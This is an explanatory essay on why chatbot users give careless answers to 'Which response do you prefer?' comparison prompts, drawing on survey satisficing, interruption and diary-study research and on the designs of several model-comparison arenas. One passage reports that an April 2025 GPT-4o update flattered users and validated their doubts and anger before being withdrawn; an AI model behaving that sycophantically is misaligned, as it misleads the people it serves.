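# Low-effort answers to chatbots' "Which response do you prefer?" prompts

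## What the prompt asks of a user, and why users take shortcuts

ChatGPT and other AI chatbots normally give one answer to each request. Occasionally they show two together and ask the user which is better. This question, a comparison prompt, appears while people are using the chatbot for their own purposes. The user's click creates a preference label, which records which answer they chose for that request. AI companies use these labels to compare versions of a model and to train new ones.

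The company learns about its models when a user studies both answers and picks the better one. But a user in a hurry may skim, settle for the first answer that looks usable, or click anything to get back to work, and the company still records a preference. Survey researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades, because people take similar shortcuts when answering questionnaires.

Preference labels for ChatGPT originally came from "AI trainers," who ranked several alternative versions of the same message, according to OpenAI's early account of the training. Cai and Li (2025) explain in *Users as Annotators* why a company might ask its users instead. Professional annotators are expensive and may know little about the subjects that people now bring to chatbots, whereas users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But users have no incentive to judge carefully, and the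 company has few ways to check whether they did.

### What a click records

The wording of ChatGPT's prompt has varied. One version, which a user copied into the OpenAI forum thread *Stupid Feature*, read "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Another, from the thread *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, opened with "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", followed by the same question. Neither version includes a criterion, so the user has to work out whether the better answer is the more accurate one or, say, the one that is quicker to use.

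The most detailed official description of what happens after the click is *Feedback*, Google's policy for AI Studio. AI Studio is a web tool for building with Google's models, and it occasionally shows side-by-side comparisons. When a user votes, Google stores the conversation history, any uploaded files, both answers, the choice, the settings, and information about which model wrote each answer. Reading time is not on the list, although the policy also mentions "system metadata", which could include it. Whatever else a company logs, the label itself only identifies the winner, so it is the same whether the user spent five minutes or half a second choosing.

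The label is also relative. The chosen answer only has to be better than the one next to it, and both can be wrong, as Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), a textbook on training models from human judgments.

### What companies do with the labels

The simplest use is counting. If users choose a new model's answer in 550 of 1,000 comparisons with the old model, the new model has a win rate of 55%. Where there are many models to rank, analysts often turn to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts pairwise results into one strength score per model. If models A and B have strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

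$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance, and a win rate of 55% corresponds to a gap in strength of about 0.2.

Developers use the same formula in training, but to score individual answers rather than whole models. A reward model learns from preference labels to predict which answer people would choose. It gives each answer a score, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. According to the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from the website of Lambert's book, that single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the psychology of the person who chose and the interface they were using. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly, making the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected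 one.

Some products feed their users' choices into training and others use them only to evaluate models, according to Lambert. OpenAI has confirmed the second use. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a last check before launch in which a small number of users try the new model and the company looks at thumbs up and down, usage patterns, and "preferences in side by side comparisons". In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the user tests looked good and the company went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The episode shows that signals of this kind can outweigh expert doubts when a company decides whether to launch. It is not evidence about careless clicking, because OpenAI did not say how much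 the side-by-side choices had contributed to the good result, and the user feedback it had added to the training of that update was thumbs data.

### Complaints on OpenAI's forum

Several users have described on OpenAI's community forum what they do when the prompt appears. Their posts show that these behaviours exist and what reasons people give for them. But a handful of posts by annoyed people is no evidence of how common the behaviours are, and the posts concern versions of the interface from different periods.

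The most detailed complaint comes from David Young, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*. On Young's iPad, the two answers appeared in narrow panes that cut off the edges of the text, so reading either one meant scrolling sideways repeatedly. When pressed for time, Young would "skip both answers or pick one randomly". Young wanted to help, had sent OpenAI detailed feedback before, and was asking for a comment box. Young also objected to the timing. One prompt arrived during long, concentrated work, and another in the middle of a late-night conversation about a parent's illness and end-of-life planning. *A/B test killing the vibe* objects more mildly that the comparison spoiled a chat, and asks whether it can be turned off.

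In *I like the way you had it before*, a user who has ChatGPT generate code for a product in development misses an earlier layout, where clicking option 1 was enough to dismiss the choice. The user thinks the model's answers are nearly always good and sees the boxes as a hindrance. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user who considers the choice unpaid testing refuses to make it and deletes the chat whenever the prompt appears.

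These reactions affect the data differently. Deleting the chat presumably leaves no label, so the company gets fewer labels from people who resent being asked. A random click leaves a label that looks like any other. A habit of clicking option 1 is worse if one model's answers appear in that position more often, because it inflates that model's win rate.

*Stupid Feature*, a forum thread, describes a separate problem with the pairs themselves. In one comparison, the two answers were practically the same apart from a capital letter. In others, both were wrong, but the prompt still required the user to pick one. A second person in the thread had asked ChatGPT to make a decision and received two opposite recommendations, so they still had to decide for themselves. Lambert also reproduces a comparison from an earlier version of ChatGPT, in which the two answers were very close in content, to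 illustrate how noisy such data can be.

It would be unfair to call a random choice between two identical answers careless, since no amount of effort would have found a better one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some material, such as a generic greeting or a routine factual reply, gives people no basis for a preference, and that if they have to rate it anyway, their responses contain no information about what they value. A random label could therefore come from a user who didn't look at the answers or from one who looked and found nothing to choose between.

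### Satisficing

The psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a theory of survey shortcuts in 1991 and presented more of the evidence for it in *Survey Research* (1999). Its central term, satisficing, comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Simon argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. Someone looking for a flat, for example, takes the first suitable one rather than viewing every flat in the city.

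Satisficing respondents leave out some of the work that a complete answer requires. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide that work into four steps. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combine these into a judgment, and turn the judgment into one of the responses on offer. Krosnick's version is nearly the same.

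For example, a developer's online shop might crash when two customers order the last item at the same moment. The developer pastes the error message and the code into a chatbot and asks for a fix. The chatbot shows two 500-word answers and a prompt to choose the better one.

The first step is understanding the question, and "prefer" could refer to the correct diagnosis, the clearer explanation, or the fix that changes the fewest lines. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same difficulty with "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. People interpret an unclear question in light of whatever they were just thinking about. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% were in favour. Immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5%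 were, apparently because they took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. A developer dealing with a crash would probably read "Which response do you prefer?" as "Which of these gets the shop running again soonest?" That is a legitimate reading, though perhaps not the one the company intended, and the developer could not correct the mismatch by answering more carefully.

In a survey, retrieval means searching one's memory. When comparing two chatbot responses, the developer has much of the material on the screen, but still has to recall how the ordering code works and which fixes have already failed, and keep the first answer in mind while reading the second.

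The user then has to judge which answer is better. Suppose the first puts a lock around the checkout code, so that only one order goes through at a time, and the second moves the stock check into a database transaction. Both stop the crash on a single machine. Once the shop runs on several servers, only the second works, because a lock inside one copy of the program doesn't protect the others. To notice this, the user has to think it through and perhaps run a test.

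The last step is clicking a button, which is easy if one of the buttons matches the developer's verdict. A forced choice is a comparison with no tie option and no way to decline, so a developer who concludes that both answers miss the cause can't record that verdict.

Krosnick distinguishes two degrees of shortcut. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but do each less thoroughly. Our developer reads the first answer, recognises a plausible diagnosis, glances at the code in the second and picks the first. The label still contains some information, since the developer would have noticed if the first answer had been nonsense. But the developer has missed the difference between a fix that works today and one that will keep working.

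In strong satisficing, people skip retrieval and judgment. Krosnick's survey respondent looks at the question superficially and chooses an answer that will seem reasonable to the interviewer, or chooses arbitrarily if the wording offers no hint. The developer who clicks at random without reading either answer is choosing arbitrarily. So was the forum user who used to click 1 to get rid of the choice, though that was a default pick, made because an option is first, nearest or easiest to select. A strong satisficer's label has nothing to do with the quality of the answers. Krosnick treats the two degrees of satisficing as regions on a continuum from full effort to almost none, and a chatbot user could easily move along it within an afternoon.

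Some of the shortcuts on Krosnick's list do not apply to comparison prompts. Survey respondents often agree with whatever statement the question contains, but these prompts contain no such statement. Respondents also give safe answers such as "don't know", which a chatbot user can do only if the prompt has a tie or skip button. Without one, a user who wants to save effort and still give an answer has to choose one of the responses.

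### Task difficulty, ability and motivation

According to Krosnick, people are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder, when they are less able to do it, and when they are less motivated to do it well. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers cannot watch a respondent skip a step. They mainly look for answers that change when the same options appear in a different order, since order should affect someone who stops at the first reasonable option much more than someone who weighs them all.

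In this theory, a task's difficulty depends on the wording of the question and the options, on how much people have to recall and keep in mind, and on distractions. The debugging comparison is hard in all three ways, because the user has to read a thousand words of technical text and compare two lines of reasoning while distracted by a broken shop. Survey evidence mostly supports the idea that difficulty matters. Krosnick cites a 1927 experiment in which order effects grew as the questions became harder and the respondents more tired. The evidence on length alone is mixed, since one study found larger effects in wordier questions and another found no relation.

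Ability covers general skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the particular topic, and having a judgment ready. This condition has the strongest support. Krosnick cites several studies in which order effects were stronger among people with more limited cognitive skills, and *Satisficing*, an early test of the theory, found more satisficing among people with less "cognitive sophistication". In another experiment, a strong order effect disappeared once people had answered earlier questions on the same topic, presumably because the relevant knowledge was already in mind. The developer knows the shop's code as well as anyone, and after an hour with the bug, the details are fresh in memory. But a developer who could tell at a glance which diagnosis was right might not have needed to ask. Users bring a chatbot the questions they find hard, so they are judging answers where their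 judgment is weakest.

Motivation seems the condition most relevant to chatbots, but its evidence fits the theory least well. Krosnick's list of influences on motivation includes enjoyment of thinking, the personal importance of the topic, fatigue, and the belief that the answers will have useful consequences. *Satisficing* reports that, contrary to the theory, people who cared little about a topic did not satisfice more than others. A later study by Krosnick and Howard Schuman also found that order effects were no stronger among people who considered the topic less important.

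That result may not carry over to the developer, who cares a great deal about the bug but has little stake in the comparison, since its benefits go to OpenAI and future users. The line "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better" is an appeal to useful consequences. At least one forum user saw the other wording, about giving feedback on a new version, as a request for free labour. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a project of academic researchers with the online marketplace eBay, reviewed the feedback tools that companies currently offer and found that common faults included "inattention to user value", unclear terms and tools that are hard to find. Comparison prompts are easy to find, but the complaint about value seems to apply to them.

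### How a chatbot user differs from a survey respondent

Tourangeau and Rasinski's survey theory expects superficial answers wherever interest is low and time is short, and in that respect it fits comparison prompts well. They had in mind an ordinary survey interview, where the respondent has nothing else to do for the moment. A person interrupted in the middle of a task probably has less patience. But the theory describes people answering a researcher's questions, and a developer's situation differs in some ways that make shortcuts more likely and others that make them less likely.

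The developer wrote the question, whereas much of the pessimism in survey research comes from questions on which people had no opinion until someone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people answered the same political questions at different times, and their answers were so weakly related that many of them seemed to have no stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that choosing between two concrete outputs can be a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that many people probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The developer can test an answer by checking whether the shop stops crashing, while a survey respondent can rarely test an opinion. On this point the chatbot user should be the better source, as Cai and Li hold.

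The developer also needs an answer. A survey respondent who ticks the wrong box loses nothing, whereas a developer who picks the worse fix may have to live with it. Lambert notes that when people give preferences at every turn of a conversation, the conversation usually continues from the answer they chose. The developer therefore has a reason to take some care, but only enough to find one fix that works, while the company wants to know which of two fixes is better. If the first answer works, reading the second takes time and gains the developer nothing. Survey respondents who satisfice fail to do what they agreed to do, but for someone with a shop to repair, satisficing is often the sensible way to work, and better instructions would not change that. The company then records the chosen answer as the better one, when the developer meant something like "good enough".

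The developer also never agreed to take part, as survey respondents do. Krosnick concedes that some respondents agree almost by reflex, but others want to express themselves or help a manufacturer make better products, and these motives can sustain their effort through at least the first few questions. Often an interviewer is also present, which would make a blatantly careless answer embarrassing. Comparison prompts appear without the user's agreement, and no one watches the user answer. Outright random clicking is therefore likely to be more common than in an interview, although the forum posts are far too few to confirm it.

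Google describes feedback in AI Studio as "always voluntary". That is harder to accept for a choice that stands between a user and the next message than for a thumbs-up button the user can ignore. OpenAI lets people opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they then give feedback, it may train on the entire conversation, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The page gives thumbs up and down as its example and does not mention comparisons. If the rule covers them too, a developer who had opted out and clicked option 1 only to get back to debugging would have allowed OpenAI to train on the whole session and on a preference the developer did not have.

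## When and how often to ask

A developer who clicks option 1 to get back to debugging is cutting short an interruption, and how disruptive that interruption is depends partly on when the prompt appears. Researchers have measured how long people take to resume interrupted work, what mistakes they make when they do, and how much stress they feel. There is less evidence on whether people also give worse answers to badly timed questions.

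### What an interruption costs

An interruption of a few seconds can make people lose their place in a task. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat seven steps in a fixed order. Each step was a quick choice about the characters on the screen, such as whether one was red or yellow. The initials of the steps spelled UNRAVEL, so the order was easy to remember. About every six steps, a box replaced the task and the student had to type a few characters before going on. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average, and afterwards students went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, about as long as a step of the task, and the error rate still doubled, from 2.0% to 4.3%.

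After an interruption, students made no more mistakes in carrying out a step than before, and they had recovered their sense of place by the second step. They lost about 0.3 seconds on the first step after the longer interruptions and no measurable time after the shorter ones. Altmann and colleagues think that people keep their place because whatever they are attending to brings the next step to mind, and that an interruption breaks this link by moving their attention elsewhere.

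The students' screens didn't show which step came next. In many earlier experiments, the display gave more clues, and people mostly resumed slowly rather than at the wrong step. A chatbot user can scroll back through the conversation, so a comparison prompt probably causes more rereading than errors. But a developer keeping a list of untried fixes in mind is in much the same position as the students.

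In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) used a task closer to office work. Forty-eight people, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager clearing an inbox after a holiday. They answered one set of twelve emails without interruption and two more sets while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes. In one of the interrupted sets, the supervisor asked about human resources, and in the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a company party.

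People finished the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, in about 20.5 minutes instead of 22.8, not counting the interruptions. They made no more errors and were just as polite, though their emails tended to be a little shorter. But their average stress rating, on a 20-point scale, rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect to lose time work faster to make up for it. If chatbot users do the same, they could easily save time by rushing their answers to the comparison prompt.

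The supervisor's questions had the same effect on the speed of the work whether they were about human resources or hot dogs. This gives little support to the idea that a comparison prompt is harmless because it concerns the user's own request. The parallel is imperfect, though, since the developer was going to read one of the two answers anyway.

The errors Mark and colleagues counted were mostly spelling mistakes and typos, which may not mean that people were thinking less well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions did lower the overall quality of people's work.

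### Good and bad moments

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They first showed 25 people recordings of ordinary computer tasks and asked them to note where each step ended and the next began. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best times to interrupt would be at the boundaries most people agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that people divided up differently.

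Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised short videos and looked up publications on professors' web pages. An experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and triggered a full-screen pop-up at a good moment, a bad moment or a random one. In the editing task, a good moment was just after the student corrected a mistake, and a bad one was halfway through a correction. The pop-up showed the first paragraph of a news story and three possible titles, and the student had to choose the right one before continuing. A comparison prompt is quite similar, since it also covers the work and requires some reading and a choice.

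Students were 56% more annoyed and 49% more frustrated when interrupted at bad moments than at good ones. They also rated the application as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at a good moment. A well-timed pop-up was not significantly more annoying than no pop-up, although a sample of sixteen is too small to show that the two are equivalent. Pop-ups at random moments were 43% more annoying than those at good moments, but this difference was not significant. Only the ratings of time pressure differed significantly between random and good moments.

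Timing had no significant effect on how long students took to return to their work. But the software recorded time only in whole seconds, so it would have missed delays as short as those Altmann and colleagues found. The clearest effect of timing was on how people felt, which fits David Young's complaint on OpenAI's forum about prompts that arrived at bad moments.

### Questions that block a web page

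These experiments measured harm to the interrupted work and provide little information about the answers people gave to the interruption. Adamczyk and Bailey found that students spent about the same time on the news question whenever it appeared, but did not report how often students chose the right title.

The closest precedent is Google Consumer Surveys, which placed short survey questions in front of articles and other web content. To keep reading, visitors had to answer a question or do something else, such as share the page. They could also ask for a different question or leave. Like comparison prompts, these questions were shown to people who had come for something else and had not agreed to take part in research.

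*Survey Experiments with Google Consumer Surveys* (Santoso, Stein and Stevenson, 2016) reports five surveys run on Google's system. Between 70% and 75% of the people shown a one-question survey did not complete it, and 94% did not complete a ten-question survey. The typical noncompletion rate for web surveys is 66%. Among those who answered, 25–42% chose "don't know", compared with about 8% in other online surveys. In a forced choice, some of the people who chose "don't know" would presumably pick an answer instead.

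Santoso and colleagues also looked for people who chose a real answer without reading the question. They repeated well-known experiments in which the wording of a question changes the result. For example, Americans are much more likely to say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". The wording cannot influence someone who has not read it, so careless answers shrink the difference. The gap was 35–40 percentage points in face-to-face interviews and 23–24 in the Google surveys. Other online samples had produced gaps of 15 to 38 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

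The result was clearer for a harder question, which asked people to choose between two responses to a disease outbreak, one with a certain outcome and one with a risky outcome. In six earlier studies, describing the outcomes as lives saved rather than lives lost shifted the choice by 32–60 points. On Google's system, the shift was 25 points.

In the ten-question survey, Santoso and colleagues followed the welfare question by asking which policy area it had been about. Of the 770 people in the analysis, 136 (18%) answered incorrectly. The welfare question's wording had an effect of only 12 points among these people, compared with 28 points among the rest. They spent an average of about four seconds on that question, while the others spent almost nine. Most respondents therefore seem to have read the question, but a substantial minority had not.

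Google's own researchers reported similar problems in *Online Microsurveys for User Experience Research* (Huffaker, Kossinets and colleagues, 2014). The most common time to answer one of these questions was four seconds. The researchers also included questions to catch inattentive people. When asked the colour of a red ball, 90% answered correctly. When told to mark "Very Often", 73% did so, compared with 97% in an earlier survey on paper. When told to ignore a question about the colour of a basketball and select "blue", only 57% did so. Where people had to type an answer, an average of 7.8% wrote nonsense such as "blah" or "who cares", and nonsense was more common on questions that more people said they couldn't answer.

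The overall results could still be fairly accurate. In 2012 Pew Research Center compared 43 results from its telephone surveys with results from Google's system. The median difference was 3 percentage points, but several gaps of 10–21 points raised the mean to 6. Carelessness is only one possible cause, since the two methods also reached different people and sometimes worded the questions differently. An error of 3 points is often tolerable in an opinion poll. It matters more when a company compares two similar models, because a new model with a true win rate of 55% is only 5 points above an even split.

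None of these studies asked the same people the same question with and without a block, so they can't show how much of the carelessness came from the blocking. There are also reasons to expect worse results from a chatbot. Google limited its questions to 125 characters, which a person can read in four seconds, but two 500-word answers take much longer. The visitors also got access to content by answering, while a chatbot user already has access to the chatbot and gains nothing comparable. When Huffaker and colleagues asked how people would prefer to get access to paid content, 47% chose a short survey, ahead of advertising or payment, although everyone in that sample had just chosen to answer one.

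Chatbot users, however, have a stake in the answers they are comparing, unlike a visitor who is asked about welfare while trying to read a news article.

### Choosing the moment

None of these researchers varied the timing of a comparison prompt in a chatbot, so any advice about timing is an inference from other settings. A chatbot could ask before it answers, with its answer, after the user finishes the task, or at a random point. The developer with the crashing shop would experience these timings quite differently.

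The developer has to wait a moment after sending the error message, so a prompt then interrupts very little. It can only ask whether the developer is willing to compare two answers, because neither exists yet. Someone who agrees may read more carefully than someone who had no choice. But a developer with a broken shop will probably refuse, so the labels will come disproportionately from people with time to spare and less urgent problems.

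The prompts that users complain about on OpenAI's forum appear with the answer, in the middle of a task. A developer who asked for a fix still remembers the error and which fixes have failed, and can use that knowledge to compare the two responses. But the developer is waiting for a fix and now has to read two before trying either, so the choice depends on which looks more convincing.

If the chatbot waits to ask until the shop is working again, it interrupts the developer at the kind of boundary where Adamczyk and Bailey's students minded interruptions least. By then the developer also knows whether the fix they used worked, but not whether the other one would have. If the chatbot showed both answers earlier, the developer has to remember the other one. If it shows the second answer only now, the developer has to study a solution to a problem that no longer exists. In *Intensive, Repeated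 Self-Report Measures*, a review of studies that question people repeatedly during daily life, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) list less reliance on memory among the main advantages of asking in the moment.

The chatbot would also have to recognise that the task was over. In Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment a person watched the screen, whereas a chatbot may see only the messages. Some users write "thanks, that fixed it", but many others presumably just leave. Users whose fix failed have more reason to come back, so a prompt on the next visit could reach too many dissatisfied people. The end of a task suits a simpler question about the one answer the developer used, such as whether it solved the problem. The reply would not be a preference label, but it could show whether the answers people prefer at first sight also work.

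Asking at random doesn't require guessing what the user is doing, and it avoids a sampling bias. A chatbot that prompts only when users seem relaxed will collect more comparisons about recipes than about crashing online shops, so the win rate will underrate a model that is unusually good at urgent debugging. However, some random prompts will interrupt users at very bad times.

A company could get most of both advantages by selecting conversations at random and waiting for a suitable point in each one, such as the first request after a change of subject. It could also exclude some conversations, for example those about a dying parent. The win rate would then not cover those conversations, but the company would know what it had left out. The gaps would be much harder to describe if the company relied on an automated guess about the user's mood instead.

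### Habits and fatigue

How a user treats a prompt may also depend on how many similar ones they have seen. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the decision was voluntary made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that people would agree more often to a polite request. Böhme and Köpsell argue that software licence agreements had trained users to accept such dialogs blindly. They inferred this habit from the pattern of clicks and did not observe it forming.

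A comparison prompt has no "accept" button, but users can click one of the answers just to dismiss it, as the forum user did with option 1. If this becomes a habit, each prompt makes the next one slightly less useful, especially if they all look the same. The experiment also suggests that making the prompt sound more voluntary could reduce the number of responses, though this might not matter much if the missing responses are the automatic ones.

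More direct evidence on repetition comes from diary studies, in which people answer questions on their phones several times a day about their mood, pain or activities. Stone and colleagues present data from 706 American adults who received up to 42 prompts in a week. Their response times fell by 32% over the week, mostly over the first nine prompts. Practice could account for much of this, since people can get quicker at familiar questions without becoming careless. In another study they cite, however, the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires in seven days. They stress that such changes do not occur in every study.

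In *The Effects of Sampling Frequency and Questionnaire Length on Perceived Burden* (2022), Eisele, Vachon and colleagues independently varied how many questionnaires students received each day and how long the questionnaires were, over two weeks. Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design* (2025), using the time students spent on each screen to estimate how many answers were careless. Students who received questionnaires more often gave more careless answers, and their carelessness increased more steeply from day to day, though not within a day. The length of the questionnaires made no difference.

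This result is not settled. *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies on participant burden*, a dissertation on the same kind of study, found that more frequent questionnaires did not increase careless answering. The result also may not carry over to chatbots, because diary participants have agreed to take part and answer far more questions in a week than most chatbot users are likely to see. If the pattern that Ulitzsch and colleagues found does carry over, a limit on prompts per user per month would help more than a limit per conversation, because the carelessness built up over days.

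The finding about length is harder to apply because a longer questionnaire has more short questions, whereas longer chatbot answers make a single question more difficult.

### Repeated votes on Arena

LMArena runs a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Unlike ChatGPT's users, these visitors know in advance that they will compare answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in July 2025, analyses votes from the previous three months and numbers each vote by its place in the visitor's session.

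About 70% of the votes were the first in their session. Since every session has exactly one first vote, the average was 1.4 votes per session, and more than half of the sessions must have ended after a single vote, even though the website is devoted to comparing models. At the other extreme, one visitor reached vote number 118. Most visitors may simply have had one question.

Fatigue is hard to isolate in later votes because the task and the mix of voters change too. Including these votes lowers the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raises that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each vote, however, the site picks two new models and normally gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation, so a Gemini model may have to continue from a competitor's answer. When LMArena looked only at cases where the previous winner was also a Gemini model, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro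 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell much less. At least some of the change therefore seems to come from the conversations rather than from tired voters. People who stay for a tenth comparison are also probably more interested in the task than those who leave after one.

A chatbot company could measure fatigue more cleanly by randomly assigning users to get, say, one prompt a month or one a week. After several months, it would show both groups comparisons between the same pair of models. If the weekly group read for less time or more strongly favoured responses in one position on the screen, the extra prompts would be the likely cause.

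A company with many users has little need to risk prompting them often to evaluate its models. With 10,000 independent comparisons, the 95% margin of sampling error in a win rate is about one percentage point either way. A service with ten million users could collect that many if one user in a thousand answered once. Asking the same people again would reduce the sampling error a little, but it would not correct errors caused by careless clicking. A company that has few users, or that needs many labels for training, has a harder choice because it may have to ask the same users often.

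## Which choices to offer: tie, both bad, skip

Even a well-timed prompt produces misleading labels if none of its buttons matches what the user thinks. The developer with the crashing shop may find the two fixes equally good, decide that both miss the cause, or have no time to compare them. A forced choice makes the developer click one of the answers in all three cases, and the company records each click as a preference.

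Companies that test food and drink also have to decide which choices to offer. The *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, from the standards organisation ASTM, lets them either force a choice between two products or add a "no preference" option. In a forced choice, tasters must pick a sample even if they do so at random, according to an older edition of the standard.

A tie button lets indifferent users give an accurate answer, and a skip button lets hurried users leave without creating a false label. But people who have a preference, or would form one after a minute's reading, can use the same buttons to save time. A skip button also changes whose preferences the company collects.

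### Three existing designs

The data company Scale AI runs a chat application in which registered users can talk to models from many developers. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application occasionally asks users to compare two answers. Users can skip the comparison before either answer appears, which is meant "to reduce bias". Those who continue see an answer from the model they have been using beside one from another model, with both models' names hidden. They can choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad".

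In the resulting ranking, a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and either kind of tie as 0.5. The ranking therefore doesn't distinguish "both good" from "both bad", although a company would want to know if users rejected both answers to a third of their coding questions. There is also no option for two equally mediocre answers, or for users who can't tell which answer is better.

Users' choices may also depend on which answer the conversation will continue from. If the user picks one answer, the conversation continues from it. After a tie, it continues from the answer of the model the user was already using. So a developer who thinks both fixes are sound but wants to build on the other model's code has a reason to vote for that model instead of choosing a tie.

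LMArena's website also gives visitors four options, but these include a plain "tie" as well as "both are bad", so two mediocre answers are easier to classify. Visitors who don't want to vote can leave after reading the answers.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects votes while programmers write code. It suggests two ways to continue the code, one above the other in random order. The programmer can press Tab to accept the top suggestion or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for it, so voting takes no extra step. There is no tie option, and a programmer who likes both suggestions equally may well press Tab because it is the easier key. The random order keeps such votes from consistently helping one model, but they still don't show which suggestion was better.

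In three months, 1,642 users received more than 4.5 million suggestions and cast 11,604 votes. Even if each pair counts as two suggestions, they voted on only about one pair in 200. Programmers rejected both suggestions in some of the other pairs, but in many they presumably didn't look at the suggestions or already knew what to type. A "both bad" key would separate these cases, but pressing it would be extra work, which the tool is designed to avoid.

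### Skipping before and after the answers appear

Ignoring both suggestions amounts to skipping after seeing the answers, and people don't skip pairs at random. Chi and colleagues found that programmers were less likely to vote the longer they had to wait for the slower of the two suggestions. The researchers therefore changed how the tool paired models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. The tool shows both suggestions at once, so a delay doesn't favour either one, but pairs with a slow model collect fewer votes.

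The quality of the suggestions can cause a more serious bias. Suppose model A writes excellent code half the time and nonsense the other half, while model B is always mediocre. Programmers who accept only excellent code will take A's good suggestions and otherwise keep typing. A will win every recorded vote, even though B's suggestion was better half the time.

A skip button that appears with a chatbot's answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a new model and an old model each give the better answer in 500 of 1,000 comparisons. The new model's wins are obvious, but its losses are due to subtle mistakes that take several minutes to find. If users skip 10% of the easy comparisons and 60% of the hard ones, and judge the rest correctly, the company records 450 wins and 200 losses for the new model, a win rate of 69% instead of 50%.

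If 350 users instead skip before the answers appear, they can't sort the comparisons this way. As long as their reasons for skipping are unrelated to which model would have won, about 325 wins and 325 losses remain, and the win rate is still 50%.

Early skips still leave the company with too few comparisons from users with urgent problems, just as prompting only relaxed users would. The company can partly correct for this because it has the requests of the people who skipped. It can see that debugging is underrepresented, for example, and give the remaining debugging comparisons more weight. To correct for late skips, it would also need to know what those users thought of the two answers, which is what the prompt was supposed to find out.

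Showdown's combination of an early skip and later ties therefore makes sense. But someone who agrees to compare may change their mind on seeing two 500-word answers. If they must click one of the four options to continue, they will give a false preference or a false tie.

### "No opinion" in surveys

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer options such as "don't know" and "no opinion". Many recommended them because people without an opinion might otherwise make one up. Krosnick's theory of satisficing raises the opposite concern, that people who have an opinion, or could form one with a little thought, will choose "no opinion" to avoid the work.

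Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined both ideas in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in household surveys. People with less education and people who put little effort into the survey were more likely to choose "no opinion". People also chose it more often on later questions, and those who answered in secret chose it more often than those who answered aloud. People with less education might really have fewer opinions on the topics, but that wouldn't explain the effects of secrecy or of a question's place in the survey, which fit satisficing better.

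The researchers also found that leaving out the no-opinion option didn't make people's answers less consistent over time or less responsive to changes in the question. Both effects would be expected if the option had been screening out made-up opinions. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that no-opinion options may not improve the data and may prevent researchers from recording some real opinions.

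Chatbot users answer in private and are often busy, so the same findings suggest that many would welcome a way to avoid answering. The high rates of "don't know" in the Google surveys that blocked web pages also suggest this. In a chatbot, the closest equivalent to "don't know" is a skip button. A tie is more ambiguous. It is the right answer for a developer who has tested both fixes and found that they work equally well, but a developer who has read neither might also click it.

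### Identical samples in taste tests

Taste tests suggest that people choose "no preference" too rarely, whereas the survey experiments suggest that they choose "no opinion" too readily. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 people pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. When the samples were potato crisps and the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. The rest reported preferring one sample. Moving the option to the first, second or third place on the sheet made no significant difference.

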